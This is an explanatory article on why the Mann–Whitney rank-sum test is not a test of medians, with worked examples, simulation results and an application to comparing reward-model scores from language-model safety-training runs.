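# Why the Mann–Whitney test is not a test of medians, and how to compare the rewards of safety-training runs

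## What does the Mann–Whitney test compute, and why is it read as a test of medians?

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, is a way to judge whether the scores in one of two independent groups tend to be higher than the scores in the other. It uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Researchers in medicine, economics and machine learning often use it when their data are not normally distributed, because they believe this rules out the more familiar t-test, which compares means. Many then report the result as a difference between medians. That interpretation depends on an assumption that the test does not check and that most reports do not mention.

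Suppose a developer has trained a language model to handle harmful requests safely and wants to know whether a new recipe (a fixed training procedure) improves on the old one. The team uses each recipe once, producing training runs A and B, and collects 300 responses from each resulting model. A reward model, which is a second model that grades responses, gives each response a number called its reward or score, where higher is better. The Mann–Whitney test on the two sets of 300 rewards gives a p-value of 0.01, and the team writes that "the median reward rose". The median may have risen, but the test can also give a p-value that small when the median has not changed.

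The distribution of a run's scores describes how often each value occurs among all the responses the model might give. The mean is the average score. A quantile is the value below which a given share of scores lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. Spread is how widely the scores scatter, and shape includes skew, multiple peaks and heavy tails. A null hypothesis is a claim about the two distributions that the analyst tries to refute, and the p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if that claim were true. Analysts usually reject the null when the p-value is below 0.05. The false rejection rate is how often they would reject a null that is true, and the usual target is 5%. Most of the trouble with the Mann–Whitney test arises because analysts are vague about which null they are testing.

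### Ranks and wins

Suppose three scores from run A are 1, 3 and 6, and three from run B are 2, 5 and 8. The Mann–Whitney test pools the six scores and ranks them from lowest to highest.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

B's ranks are 2, 4 and 6, which sum to 12. The smallest possible rank sum for three scores is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Subtracting this from 12 gives the test statistic, U = 6.

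U is also a count of wins. The rank of a B score equals the number of A scores below it plus the number of B scores up to and including itself. Over all three B scores the second part always adds up to 1 + 2 + 3, which is exactly the amount subtracted. So U is the number of pairs, one score from each run, in which B's score is the higher. Here the 2 beats one A score, the 5 beats two and the 8 beats all three: 6 wins in 9 pairs. (Books differ on whether to subtract the minimum, and some count A's wins instead. The p-value comes out the same.)

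Dividing U by the number of pairs gives 0.67. This estimates the probability of superiority,

θ = P(Y > X) + ½P(Y = X),

where X is a random score from run A and Y a random score from run B. It is the chance that B's score beats A's, with ties counting half. Ties matter in practice, since a judge model that grades on a ten-point scale will produce a great many of them. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy, and this is what makes each tie count as half a win in U.

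For the p-value, suppose both runs share a single distribution. Then every way of dealing three of the six ranks to B is equally likely. There are 20 ways, and 7 of them give B a rank sum of 12 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 7/20 = 0.35. With larger samples a normal approximation replaces the counting. For m scores from A and n from B, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives U a null mean of mn/2 and a null variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12. Dividing by mn, and the variance by its square, turns these into a mean of ½ and a variance of

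(m + n + 1) / (12mn)

for the estimate of θ. With 300 responses per run and no ties, the standard deviation is about 0.024, and B needs to win only some 54.6% of the pairs for a two-sided p-value under 0.05. The variance formula, like the count of 20 arrangements, presupposes that the two distributions are identical.

This calculation doesn't use medians, and the test's inventors weren't writing about them either. Frank Wilcoxon, an industrial chemist, published the rank-sum method in a three-page paper in 1945. According to *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012), he wanted a quick, approximate way to check whether a difference was significant, and he covered only samples of equal size. *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, in Significance, reproduces one of his original data sets, which compares the percentage of flies killed by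 two spray preparations in eight trials each. The second preparation has a rank sum of 45 against a minimum of 36, so it wins 9 of 64 pairs, and θ is 0.14.

Two years later, Mann and Whitney (1947) generalized the method in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*. Their null hypothesis was that X and Y have the same distribution. Their alternative was that Y is stochastically larger than X, meaning that for every threshold, Y is more likely than X to exceed it. They proved that the test is consistent against such alternatives, which means that the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis approaches 1 as the samples grow.

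### When a rejection does bear on the median

The Mann–Whitney test can be read as a test of medians if one distribution is the other moved along the scale, with the same spread and shape. This reference calls that assumption pure shift. Y then behaves like X′ + Δ, where X′ is a fresh draw from A's distribution and Δ is a fixed number. B wins a pair whenever X − X′ is less than Δ. Because X and X′ are interchangeable, X − X′ is positive exactly as often as it is negative. So θ is ½ when Δ is zero, above ½ when Δ is positive and below ½ when Δ is negative. B's median is A's median plus Δ, so a rejection is evidence that Δ is not zero and that the medians differ.

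But B's mean is also A's mean plus Δ, and every quantile shifts by Δ too. Under pure shift, "the median rose" and "the mean rose" are therefore equivalent, and the test gives no reason to prefer the first wording. Without pure shift, they are no longer equivalent. According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, the null hypothesis is equal medians only if the groups differ in location alone; otherwise it is that X falls below Y with probability one half.

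The argument works under a weaker assumption than pure shift. If the analyst can assume that the distributions are either identical or ordered in Mann and Whitney's sense, a rejection points to a difference in every quantile, including the median, though the size of the difference may vary across quantiles. This weaker assumption fails when the distributions cross, for instance because a new recipe improves most responses and makes a few much worse. When software and textbooks state an assumption, they state pure shift. It can hardly hold exactly on a judge's ten-point scale, since a run that already scores some tens cannot move up as a whole.

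Analysts who assume a pure shift usually estimate its size, Δ, with the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the differences found by subtracting every A score from every B score. In the example the nine differences are −4, −1, −1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the estimate is 2. The medians of the two samples are 3 and 5, which also differ by 2.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate matches the difference in medians here only by coincidence. If A's worst score drops from 1 to −1 and B's best rises from 8 to 10, no rank changes, so U, θ and the p-value stay the same. The medians are still 3 and 5, a difference of 2, but the nine differences are now −4, −1, −1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 11, so the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 3. The mean of Y − X always equals the mean of Y minus the mean of X, but this is not always true of medians. The R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the help page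 for the rank-sum test in the statistical language R, warns that reading the estimate as a difference in medians is "a common misconception". Newson's *Robust confidence intervals for Hodges-Lehmann median differences* gives the same warning to users of Stata, another statistics package.

For continuous scores, θ = ½ means that the median of Y − X is zero, and *The robusTest package* (2022) writes the null hypothesis in that form. The test therefore concerns the median of the differences, which could easily be mistaken for the difference in medians.

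### How the condition went missing

By 2001 the confusion was common enough for the *British Medical Journal* to publish an article correcting it. Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, observed that researchers commonly regard the t-test as a test of means and the Mann–Whitney test as a test of medians, and called the claim about the Mann–Whitney test "not strictly true". Hart quoted the help text of Minitab, a statistics package, which described the test as "a two-sample rank test for the difference between two population medians". The help text gave the condition that both populations have the same shape only in the next sentence, so a user who stopped after the first would have been misled.

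Hart then went through a year of the journal's papers and picked out five in which the published summaries suggested more than a shift. One compared how long patients survived after referral to a hospital-at-home service. Median survival was 16 days for those admitted to the service and 8 for those not admitted. The lower quartiles were 5 and 3 days, and the upper quartiles 42.5 and 18. The gap grows from 2 days at the lower quartile to 8 at the median and 24.5 at the upper quartile, so no single Δ can describe it. Hart suggested that one group lived about twice as long as the other. The medians did differ in this case, but reporting them alone hid most of the difference between the groups.

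In much teaching material the condition has disappeared. The lecture notes of van Elst (2013), in *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, name the method a test "for a population median" in the section heading and write the null hypothesis as an equality of two medians, with no requirement of equal shape. A parenthesis concedes that the comparison is "rather" one of mean ranks, which is right, but the formal hypotheses do not reflect it. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* likewise describes the test as one of differences between medians. From there the habit passes into research papers. A machine-learning paper on guessing how people travel, *Transportation Modes Classification Using Feature Engineering* (2018), explains a small p-value as meaning that "the medians of the two samples are not equal". (The medians of the samples are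 there to be looked at and need no test. The open question is about the distributions behind them.)

People misread the test partly because tests of this kind are usually called "non-parametric". *Michscan* (2025), a paper on detecting tampered neural networks, introduces the Mann–Whitney test as one that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and a few lines later lists equal shape and spread among its necessary conditions. Both statements are correct under pure shift, where the distributions can have any shape as long as both groups share it. A reader who remembers only the first statement will conclude that the shapes don't need to match.

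Flow charts for choosing a test probably make things worse, because they start from the data rather than the question. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a review of 25 statistics textbooks, found that ten offered such a chart or table, often with a branch for whether the data are normal. The review covers the Wilcoxon test for paired data, a close relative of the Mann–Whitney test. The books disagreed widely over what it compares, with some referring to "differences between groups" and others to location or the median. An analyst who follows such a chart switches from a test of means to a rank test because the data look skewed, without ever deciding which feature of the distributions (the target quantity) to estimate. The problem is not limited to medians. Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing*, surveyed 32 economics papers that used Wilcoxon tests and judged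 that all of them claimed evidence that one method was better without the assumptions needed to support that claim.

### One rule, several hypotheses

The Mann–Whitney test can be paired with more than one null hypothesis. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, separate the decision rule (compute U, reject if it is extreme) from the hypotheses that an analyst attaches to it. They call each pair of null and alternative hypotheses, with its assumptions, a perspective, and they describe many perspectives that share the same rule and p-value. What a rejection means depends on which perspective the analyst adopts.

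Two properties decide whether the rule suits a perspective. It is valid if the false rejection rate stays within the target for every pair of distributions in the null, and consistent if it has the property Mann and Whitney proved, now for every pair in the alternative. The economist Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, works through Fay and Proschan's list, and these are some of the entries for the rank test:

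| Null: the distributions are | Alternative: the distributions | Valid | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | differ by a pure shift | yes | yes |
| identical | are such that one is stochastically larger | yes | yes |
| identical | have θ different from ½ | yes | yes |
| identical | differ in any way | yes | no |
| identical | have different means | yes | no |

The assumption in each row rules out some pairs of distributions. The first rules out every pair that differs in spread or shape, so a rejection under it is also evidence that the medians differ. The third rules out far fewer pairs, so a rejection under it supports only a claim about θ.

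Healy's example for the fourth row is a set of mathematics scores from about 10,900 boys and 10,600 girls in American schools. The girls' mean is higher by 0.03 points, the boys' median is higher by 0.08, and the variances are 152 for the boys and 135 for the girls. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in variance in samples this large, yet the rank test does not reject the null hypothesis, because the groups differ almost entirely in spread, which a count of wins cannot detect. Healy advises choosing the perspective first, and not basing the choice between a t-test and a rank test on whether the data look normal.

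None of the five rows has "the medians are equal" as its null, which is the hypothesis the developer's team believed it had rejected. Healy does list a perspective that amounts to this null in the simplest case, where two normal distributions have equal means and possibly different variances. The mean of a normal distribution is also its median, so the medians are equal too, but the Mann–Whitney test is not valid for this null. Here θ is exactly ½, but the test's variance formula is wrong. The later, related Brunner–Munzel test replaces that formula. With skewed distributions, θ can differ from ½ even when the medians are equal, as in the counterexamples of *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians*, and larger samples then make the test more likely to falsely reject equal medians.

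## How can the test reject when the medians are equal, and how often does it?

Differences in shape and differences in spread can each make the Mann–Whitney test reject when the medians are equal, but in different ways. A difference in shape can move θ away from ½. The test then detects a real imbalance in wins, and the mistake is to report it as a higher median. A difference in spread can leave θ at exactly ½ but make its estimate vary more between samples than the test's variance formula allows. The test then rejects too often, even as a test of whether θ is ½. As the samples grow, the rejection rate approaches 100% if θ differs from ½. If only the variance is wrong, the rate stays roughly constant, at a level that can be close to zero but cannot exceed about 26%.

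### Equal medians with θ above ½

Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel’s instead of Mann-Whitney’s U test*, gives a pair of distributions that can be worked out by hand. Run A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of run B's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other half between 0.5 and 1.5. Both medians are 0.5. The two distributions are identical below the median, but B's scores extend twice as far above it as A's.

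We can find θ by splitting each run at its median. A random score is equally likely to come from the lower or upper half of its run, so a random pair falls into one of four combinations of halves, each with probability ¼.

| A's score | B's score | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| lower half | lower half | ½ |
| upper half | lower half | 0 |
| lower half | upper half | 1 |
| upper half | upper half | ¾ |

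The ¾ needs a short calculation. A's score lies between 0.5 and 1. Half the time B's score is above 1 and wins for certain. Otherwise it lies on the same interval as A's, evenly spread, and has an even chance. That makes ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Averaging the four rows gives

θ = (½ + 0 + 1 + ¾) / 4 = 0.5625.

B wins 56% of pairs although the medians are the same.

The same table works for any two continuous distributions with a common median. The 0 and the 1 never change, so

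θ = ¼(1 + θ_L + θ_U),

where θ_L is B's chance of winning when both scores come from the lower halves and θ_U is its chance when both come from the upper halves. Equal medians give θ = ½ only if θ_L and θ_U add up to 1, which means that any advantage in the upper halves has to cancel against a disadvantage in the lower halves. Nothing in the definition of a median forces this. Since θ_L and θ_U can each be anything from 0 to 1, all that equal medians guarantee is a θ between ¼ and ¾.

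A normal approximation gives the rejection rate. With 100 responses per run, the null standard deviation of the estimate is 0.0409, so the test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 × 0.0409 = 0.080 away from ½. For Karch's pair, the estimate has a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of 0.0411. The upper cut-off of 0.580 is 0.43 standard deviations above that mean, so the estimate exceeds it about 33% of the time. Larger samples shrink the standard deviation but don't change the mean, so the test rejects more often.

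| Responses per run | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 300 | 75% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

Karch simulated this pair with group sizes from 10 to 1,000, and the rejection rate again climbed towards 100%. A team with 300 responses per run, like the one in the opening example, would report a difference in medians three times out of four when there is none. The test is consistent against every alternative in which θ differs from ½, meaning that its rejection rate approaches 100% as the groups grow. At small enough significance levels, it is consistent against no others. The mathematician van Dantzig proved both results in 1951, as Grendár (2025) recounts in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*.

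For two samples of equal size n, the test rejects about half the time once n reaches (1.96 / (θ − ½))² / 6. For Karch's pair, that is 164 responses per run. For a much smaller difference in shape, with θ = 0.51, it is about 6,400. Clinical trials rarely have that many patients per group, but a developer whose reward model grades responses automatically can easily collect enough scores for such small differences to affect the result.

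B's mean is also higher than A's, at 0.625 against 0.5, and so is every quantile above the median. The runs do differ, in a way that many people would call an improvement, and it would be correct to say that B tends to score higher, but not that its median is higher. This can happen even when the distributions don't cross. Here B is at least as likely as A to exceed any threshold, and exactly as likely for thresholds up to 0.5. Mann and Whitney's ordering required B to be more likely at every threshold, which would have made the medians differ.

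Reflecting both distributions about 0.5 gives a case that would worry a safety team more. The better halves of the two runs are identical, but B's worse half now reaches twice as far below the median as A's. A team that looked only at the medians would miss this, because they are still equal. θ is 0.4375, and the test rejects at the same rates as before, but now in A's favour.

### Cases with actual scores

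A data set on UCLA's statistical advice pages shows the same effect with 60 observations per group. The first group has twenty scores each of −2, 0 and 5. The second has twenty each of −1, 0 and 10. Both medians are 0, but the test gives p = 0.031.

We can check this by counting wins, with a tie as half a win. There are nine combinations of values, each covering 400 pairs. The second group's −1 beats only the first group's −2, for one win. Its 0 beats the −2 and ties with the 0, for 1.5 wins. Its 10 beats all three values, for three wins. The total is 5.5 wins out of 9, so the estimated θ is 0.61. After the usual adjustment for ties, this is 2.16 standard deviations from ½, which matches the published p-value. The advice page describes such cases as "possible, although not very common". "Not very common" seems too reassuring, at least for scores on a coarse scale.

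A real case comes from a European opinion survey that Karch analysed to demonstrate the Brunner–Munzel test. In it, 14,430 women and 12,199 men reported how often they had felt downhearted and depressed in the past four weeks.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Most of the time | All the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38.7% | 33.6% | 21.7% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Women | 31.0% | 33.5% | 26.7% | 7.4% | 1.5% |

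The median answer is "rarely" for both women and men. Yet a random woman reports more frequent low feelings than a random man with probability 0.554, counting ties as half. The Mann–Whitney statistic calculated from these frequencies is about 16 standard deviations from its null value, so the p-value is far below 0.001. The test detected a real difference, because women reported depressive feelings more often, but the median answer is too coarse to show it. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several more counterexamples, some real and some constructed.

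A scale with few values makes equal medians likely, because a median on such a scale stays put until enough responses have moved to carry it to the next value. It also lets θ stray further. With ties, the limit of ¾ no longer applies. In an invented therapy trial of Karch's, 40% of the control group show no improvement and 60% slight improvement, while in the treatment group 60% show slight improvement and 40% are free of symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups. A random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time and never does worse, so θ is 0.64 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.82. (The limit for tied scores is 0.875. A distribution approaches it when just under half of A's scores lie below the common median and just under half of B's lie above it, with all the rest exactly on it.)

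Karch uses this trial to argue that θ is usually closer than the median to what researchers want to know, because θ compares individuals directly, whereas comparing medians first reduces each group to one number. The example supports that preference. It is also a reason not to use the two interchangeably, since here θ shows a large benefit and the medians show none.

### When the medians differ and the test stays silent

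The opposite error comes from the same arithmetic. Take the original pair and move all of run B's scores down by a fixed amount, so that B's median falls from 0.5 to some lower value M. As long as M stays between 0 and 0.5, repeating the calculation of θ gives a compact result:

θ = (1 + M)² / 4.

At M = 0.5 this gives 0.5625, as it should. It equals ½ when M = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. B's median is then 0.086 lower than A's, on a scale where A's scores run from 0 to 1, but the wins B gains from its longer upper half exactly offset those it loses from its lower median. The test therefore can't detect the difference in medians, and it rejects in about 5.7% of comparisons however many responses the team collects.

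When M is between 0.414 and 0.5, B's median is lower than A's but θ is above ½, so the test tends to favour B. At M = 0.46, θ is 0.533. With 1,000 responses per run, the test then rejects about 72% of the time, almost always in B's favour. A team that reads this result as a difference in medians will report that the median rose when it fell.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, call this a directional error and explain why it accompanies inflated rejection rates. Their argument concerns permutation tests of means, but it carries over to medians. If a test rejects very often for two distributions with equal medians, shifting B down by a small enough amount hardly changes the rejection rate, and most of the rejections are then in the wrong direction. This should trouble even an analyst who considers a false rejection a harmless claim about a trivial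 difference.

### Equal θ with the wrong standard error

If two distributions are symmetric about the same centre, θ = ½ however much their spreads differ. The upper half of each mirrors its lower half, so θ_U = 1 − θ_L, and the two halves cancel in the formula above. If B is the wider run, its best scores win more often and its worst scores lose more often, by the same amount. Hart called the Mann–Whitney test "a test of both location and shape", which is a little too broad, since the test has no power to detect this kind of difference. It can still reject too often, because its variance formula is wrong in this case.

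To see what the correct variance is, consider one score y from run B. Its expected share of wins is the proportion of A's distribution that lies below it, F_A(y). The estimate of θ is an average over both samples, so it varies partly because these shares differ between B's scores and partly because the corresponding shares differ between A's scores. In large samples of m scores from A and n from B,

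Var(estimate) ≈ Var(F_B(X))/m + Var(F_A(Y))/n.

Grendár derives this, along with corrections for small samples. When the distributions are identical, F_A(Y) and F_B(X) are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has variance 1/12. The sum is then (m + n)/(12mn), which is close to the null variance of (m + n + 1)/(12mn). When the distributions differ, the two variances usually move away from 1/12, but the test still uses 1/12 for both.

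Suppose, as an extreme case, that run A gives nearly the same cautious reply to every prompt and always scores close to 6, while run B scores far above 6 or far below it, equally often. Each B score is then either above every A score or below every A score. The estimate of θ is just the share of B's n scores that are high, so it varies like the share of heads in n coin tosses, with variance 1/(4n). The number of responses from run A doesn't affect this variance, although the test's formula gives a smaller variance as that number grows.

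With 1,000 responses from A and 20 from B, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.065, and the test rejects if B wins more than 62.8% or fewer than 37.2% of the pairs. This happens when 13 or more of B's 20 scores are high, or 7 or fewer. Since each score is equally likely to be high or low, the test rejects 26% of the time. If A instead supplies 20 responses and B supplies 1,000, the cut-offs stay the same, but the share of high scores among B's 1,000 responses will almost never fall outside them, so the false rejection rate is close to zero.

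Dividing 1/(4n) by the null variance gives a simple rule for this limit. The true variance is

3m / (m + n)

times the one that the test assumes, where m is the size of the narrower sample. For samples of equal size the ratio is 1.5. The usual cut-off of 1.96 assumed standard deviations is then only 1.60 true ones, and the false rejection rate is 11%. The ratio approaches 3 when nearly all the scores come from the narrower run, which gives the 26%, and falls towards 0 when nearly all come from the wider run. A wider sample exactly twice as large as the narrower one happens to give the correct 5%.

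For scores without ties, no pair of distributions with θ = ½ can make the test reject more often than this in large samples. To see why, suppose we estimated θ from non-overlapping pairs, using each score at most once. There would be as many pairs as scores in the smaller sample, and each pair would behave like a coin toss, so the variance of the estimate would be ¼ divided by the number of pairs. The full estimate is the average of all such estimates, and averaging cannot raise the variance. This limits the rejection rate to 11% for samples of equal size and 26% overall.

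The ratio depends on how the scores are divided between the runs, not on their total number, so more data does not help. Grendár compared two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, using 1,000 observations from each, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The estimates averaged 0.50001, close to the true value of 0.5, but their standard deviation was 0.0155, whereas the test assumes 0.0129. This difference would produce a false rejection rate of about 10%, even with samples this large.

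### Realistic differences in spread

Few pairs of runs will differ as much as a coin toss and a constant. For normal distributions with a common mean, Grendár's arcsine formula gives the exact values in between:

Var(F_A(Y)) = arcsin(σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) / 2π,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two runs. Exchanging A and B gives the other variance. With equal spreads the arcsine of ½ is π/6, and the result is 1/12 again.

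Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) simulated many such pairs, with 100,000 repetitions each, in *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples*. The table compares some of their results for the Mann–Whitney test with the rates that the large-sample formula predicts.

| Ratio of standard deviations | Size of narrower sample | Size of wider sample | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
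| 3 | 30 | 30 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 75 | 15 | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The agreement is close even with 15 scores in one group. Equal sample sizes prevent most of the inflation in the rejection rate. Even when one spread is twice the other, which is a large difference, the formula gives 5.9% for equal samples, and few people would change their methods over an extra 0.9 percentage points. The rate is seriously inflated only when the run with the wider spread has fewer responses. This could easily happen if a team compares a few hundred responses from a new model with a baseline that already has thousands of scored responses.

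A false rejection rate far below 5% makes the test more likely to miss real differences. At a ratio of 3, with 15 scores from the narrower run and 75 from the wider one, the test rejects only when the deviation reaches 2.7 true standard deviations. It therefore detects a real difference only about a fifth of the time when a correctly calibrated test would detect it half the time.

Scores on a short scale behave similarly. Nowak and colleagues also compared two distributions on a five-point scale, with θ equal to ½ and one distribution clearly wider than the other. The test rejected 5.8% of the time with 30 scores in each group, 12.1% with 15 scores from the wider distribution and 75 from the narrower, and 1.2% with those sizes swapped. They concluded that how well the tests control their error rates depends largely on the pattern of spreads and sample sizes, not on the type of distribution.

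The description of Karch's second simulation appears to have the sample sizes the wrong way round. The simulation is meant to show that the Mann–Whitney test is unreliable for θ = ½. Both populations are normal with mean 0. The first has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, and according to the text the second sample is always twice as large as the first. The plotted false rejection rate is stable at around 9%. But if the wider population supplies the larger sample, as described, the test should reject too seldom, and the formula gives a rate of 3.3%. If the wider population supplies the smaller sample, the formula gives 8.7%, which fits the plot. (Reading the 4 as a standard deviation does not resolve the mismatch, since the two rates would then be 3.4% and 12.1%.) Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. At a ratio of 3, with samples of 15 and 30, the rate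 was 10.6% when the wider group was the smaller and 3.2% when it was the larger. The 9% figure therefore applies when the wider group is half the size of the other. Karch's main point still holds, because the rate stays above 5% and does not fall as the samples grow.

Karch's other pair has equal medians and θ = 0.5625. With equal sample sizes, its true variance exceeds the null variance by less than 2%, so the rejections come almost entirely from the shift in θ. The Brunner–Munzel test would remove the inflation caused by spread but would still reject for that pair.

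### Why the exact version does not help

Statistical software often offers an "exact" Mann–Whitney test, which replaces the normal approximation with a count of arrangements, like the 7 out of 20 in the earlier example with six scores. It doesn't avoid these problems, because the count also relies on the two distributions being identical.

Six scores are enough to show this. Suppose again that A's three scores always cluster together and that each of B's three lands above or below the cluster with equal probability. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level rejects when B takes the top three ranks, which is one arrangement in 20. The 5% rate assumes that all 20 arrangements are equally likely, but here many of them, such as A and B alternating, cannot occur. All three of B's scores land above the cluster one time in eight, so the test's false rejection rate is 12.5%.

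In larger samples, the exact test and the normal approximation give nearly the same results. For scores without ties, (m + n + 1)/(12mn) is exactly the variance of the estimate across all arrangements, so the exact test uses the same wrong variance. Chung and Romano prove a more general result about permutation tests, which shuffle the scores between the groups and recompute the statistic each time. In large samples, the shuffled statistic behaves as if both groups came from a single mixture of the two distributions. The test therefore compares the observed result with the variation expected if both runs followed that mixture. When the actual runs differ in spread, their comparison generally varies by a different amount.

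Chung and Romano note that equal sample sizes are enough to make the errors of a permutation test of means disappear in large samples. The Mann–Whitney test lacks this protection, as the limit of 11% for equal samples shows, although it comes fairly close when the difference in spread is moderate. Karch (2023), in *bmtest*, traces the problem to a pooled estimate of variance. The Mann–Whitney test pools the ranks of both groups just as Student's t-test pools the raw scores, and both tests go wrong when the groups differ in both spread and sample size. Analysts who have replaced Student's t-test with Welch's version, which does not pool, reintroduce the problem if they then switch to the Mann–Whitney test.

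### How often it happens across many settings

In *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test under scrutiny*, Fagerland and Sandvik (2009) concluded from simulations that even small differences in spread, combined with moderate skewness, can push the false rejection rate far from 5%.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 scores have equal medians and a skewness of 3, but one has a 10% larger standard deviation. With normal data and equal sample sizes, a difference in spread this small would hardly matter. But if the scores follow gamma distributions, a common family of skewed distributions, then at this skewness they pile up just above a lower limit. Because the medians are equal, this limit is slightly lower for the wider group, and about 18% of that group's scores fall below every score in the narrower group. The wider group's longer upper tail offsets only part of this. A rough numerical calculation puts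 θ at about 0.48, which with 1,000 scores per group is enough for the test to reject more than a third of the time.

A difference in spread makes the standard error wrong, and when the distributions are skewed it also moves θ away from ½, so the rejection rate climbs with sample size. The value of θ stays at ½ only if the distributions are symmetric or the effects in their upper and lower halves happen to cancel. Scores bunched near the top of a scale would move θ in the opposite direction.

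In another simulation, designed to resemble psychological data, Karch found that the Mann–Whitney test's false rejection rate was below 4% or above 6% in about 16% of conditions. At the largest sample size, the rate still ranged from 3.2% to 10.2%.

The 16% is a share of the conditions on a grid chosen for one simulation, so it is a poor guide to how often the test misleads in practice. A grid with more unequal sample sizes or larger differences in spread would yield a higher figure. For any one comparison, the rate depends on how far θ is from ½ when the medians are equal, on the ratio of the spreads, and on which run supplies more of the scores.

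## Do the rewards of safety-trained models differ in spread and shape?

Under a pure shift, a new recipe would improve the worst, typical and best responses by the same number of points. There is no reason to expect safety training to do this, and in most published score distributions it doesn't. The departures range from a slight narrowing of the spread to a case in which one model gets a perfect score every time and the other's scores vary widely.

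### Why training changes more than the average

Successful safety training tends to bunch scores near the top of a judge's scale, because bad responses can improve but those already at the top can't score any higher. A model that declines harmful requests often does so in much the same words, so a reward model will probably give its refusals similar scores, which form a separate peak. A few responses may still score very low.

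Suppose run A answers 60% of prompts well, with scores around 8, and 40% badly, with scores around 2. Run B's recipe turns three quarters of the bad responses into refusals, which also score around 8. The mean rises from 5.6 to 7.4 and the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 1.8, but the median stays close to 8. If the scores around 8 have the same distribution in both runs, and so do the scores around 2, a random score from B is higher than a random score from A 65% of the time.

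Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of safety training, allows a more precise prediction. Developers train the model to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as a tilt of the original distribution.

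If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilt shifts their distribution up by σ²/β without changing its spread or shape. The shift is four times as large for a prompt whose rewards have twice the standard deviation, so the pooled rewards from many prompts generally change in spread and shape. If the rewards are skewed, the spread changes even for a single prompt. For small gains, the variance changes by a proportion equal to the skewness times the gain in mean reward, measured in standard deviations.

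Typical values of the skewness come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They drew 8,192 responses to each of four chat prompts from one 4-billion-parameter model and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four reward distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. With skewness in that range, a recipe that raised the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation would reduce the variance by about 2% to 7.5%. The reward distributions of close variants of a model may therefore differ by nearly a pure shift on any one prompt.

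*Optimal Use of Preferences* also has a result that supports using the Mann–Whitney test. Tilting never lowers the chance that a score exceeds a given threshold, either for each prompt or for the pooled scores. If the scores are continuous, tilting raises that chance at every threshold within their range. This is Mann and Whitney's ordering, so a rejection would be evidence about the median. But the proof assumes that the training reward measures quality correctly, and it compares a model only with its own starting point. Two recipes can both improve on the same starting point and still produce distributions that cross.

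Some recipes deliberately target one end of the distribution. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, compared ordinary RLHF, which maximizes the average reward, with a version that concentrates on the worst outcomes in each batch. They asked two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue film reviews and online comments without negativity or abuse. The risk-averse version had its largest advantage on the most negative or toxic prompts. After one film-review prompt that scored −2.99, the ordinary version's continuation scored −1.50 and the risk-averse version's scored +0.69. A single Δ can't describe a difference between recipes that depends so much on the prompt.

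### Measured distributions

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six variants of a model with between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples and plotted the distribution of safety rewards for the different amounts. As the amount of safety data grew, the mean reward rose and the left tail, which holds the most unsafe responses, gradually disappeared. The lowest scores must therefore have risen by more than the rest.

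Meta also placed a safety instruction before each adversarial prompt. Rewards rose considerably on prompts whose responses had scored low without the instruction, and sometimes fell on those whose responses had scored high. Some of that pattern would appear even if the instruction had no effect, because a response that scores unusually low by chance will usually be followed by a better one.

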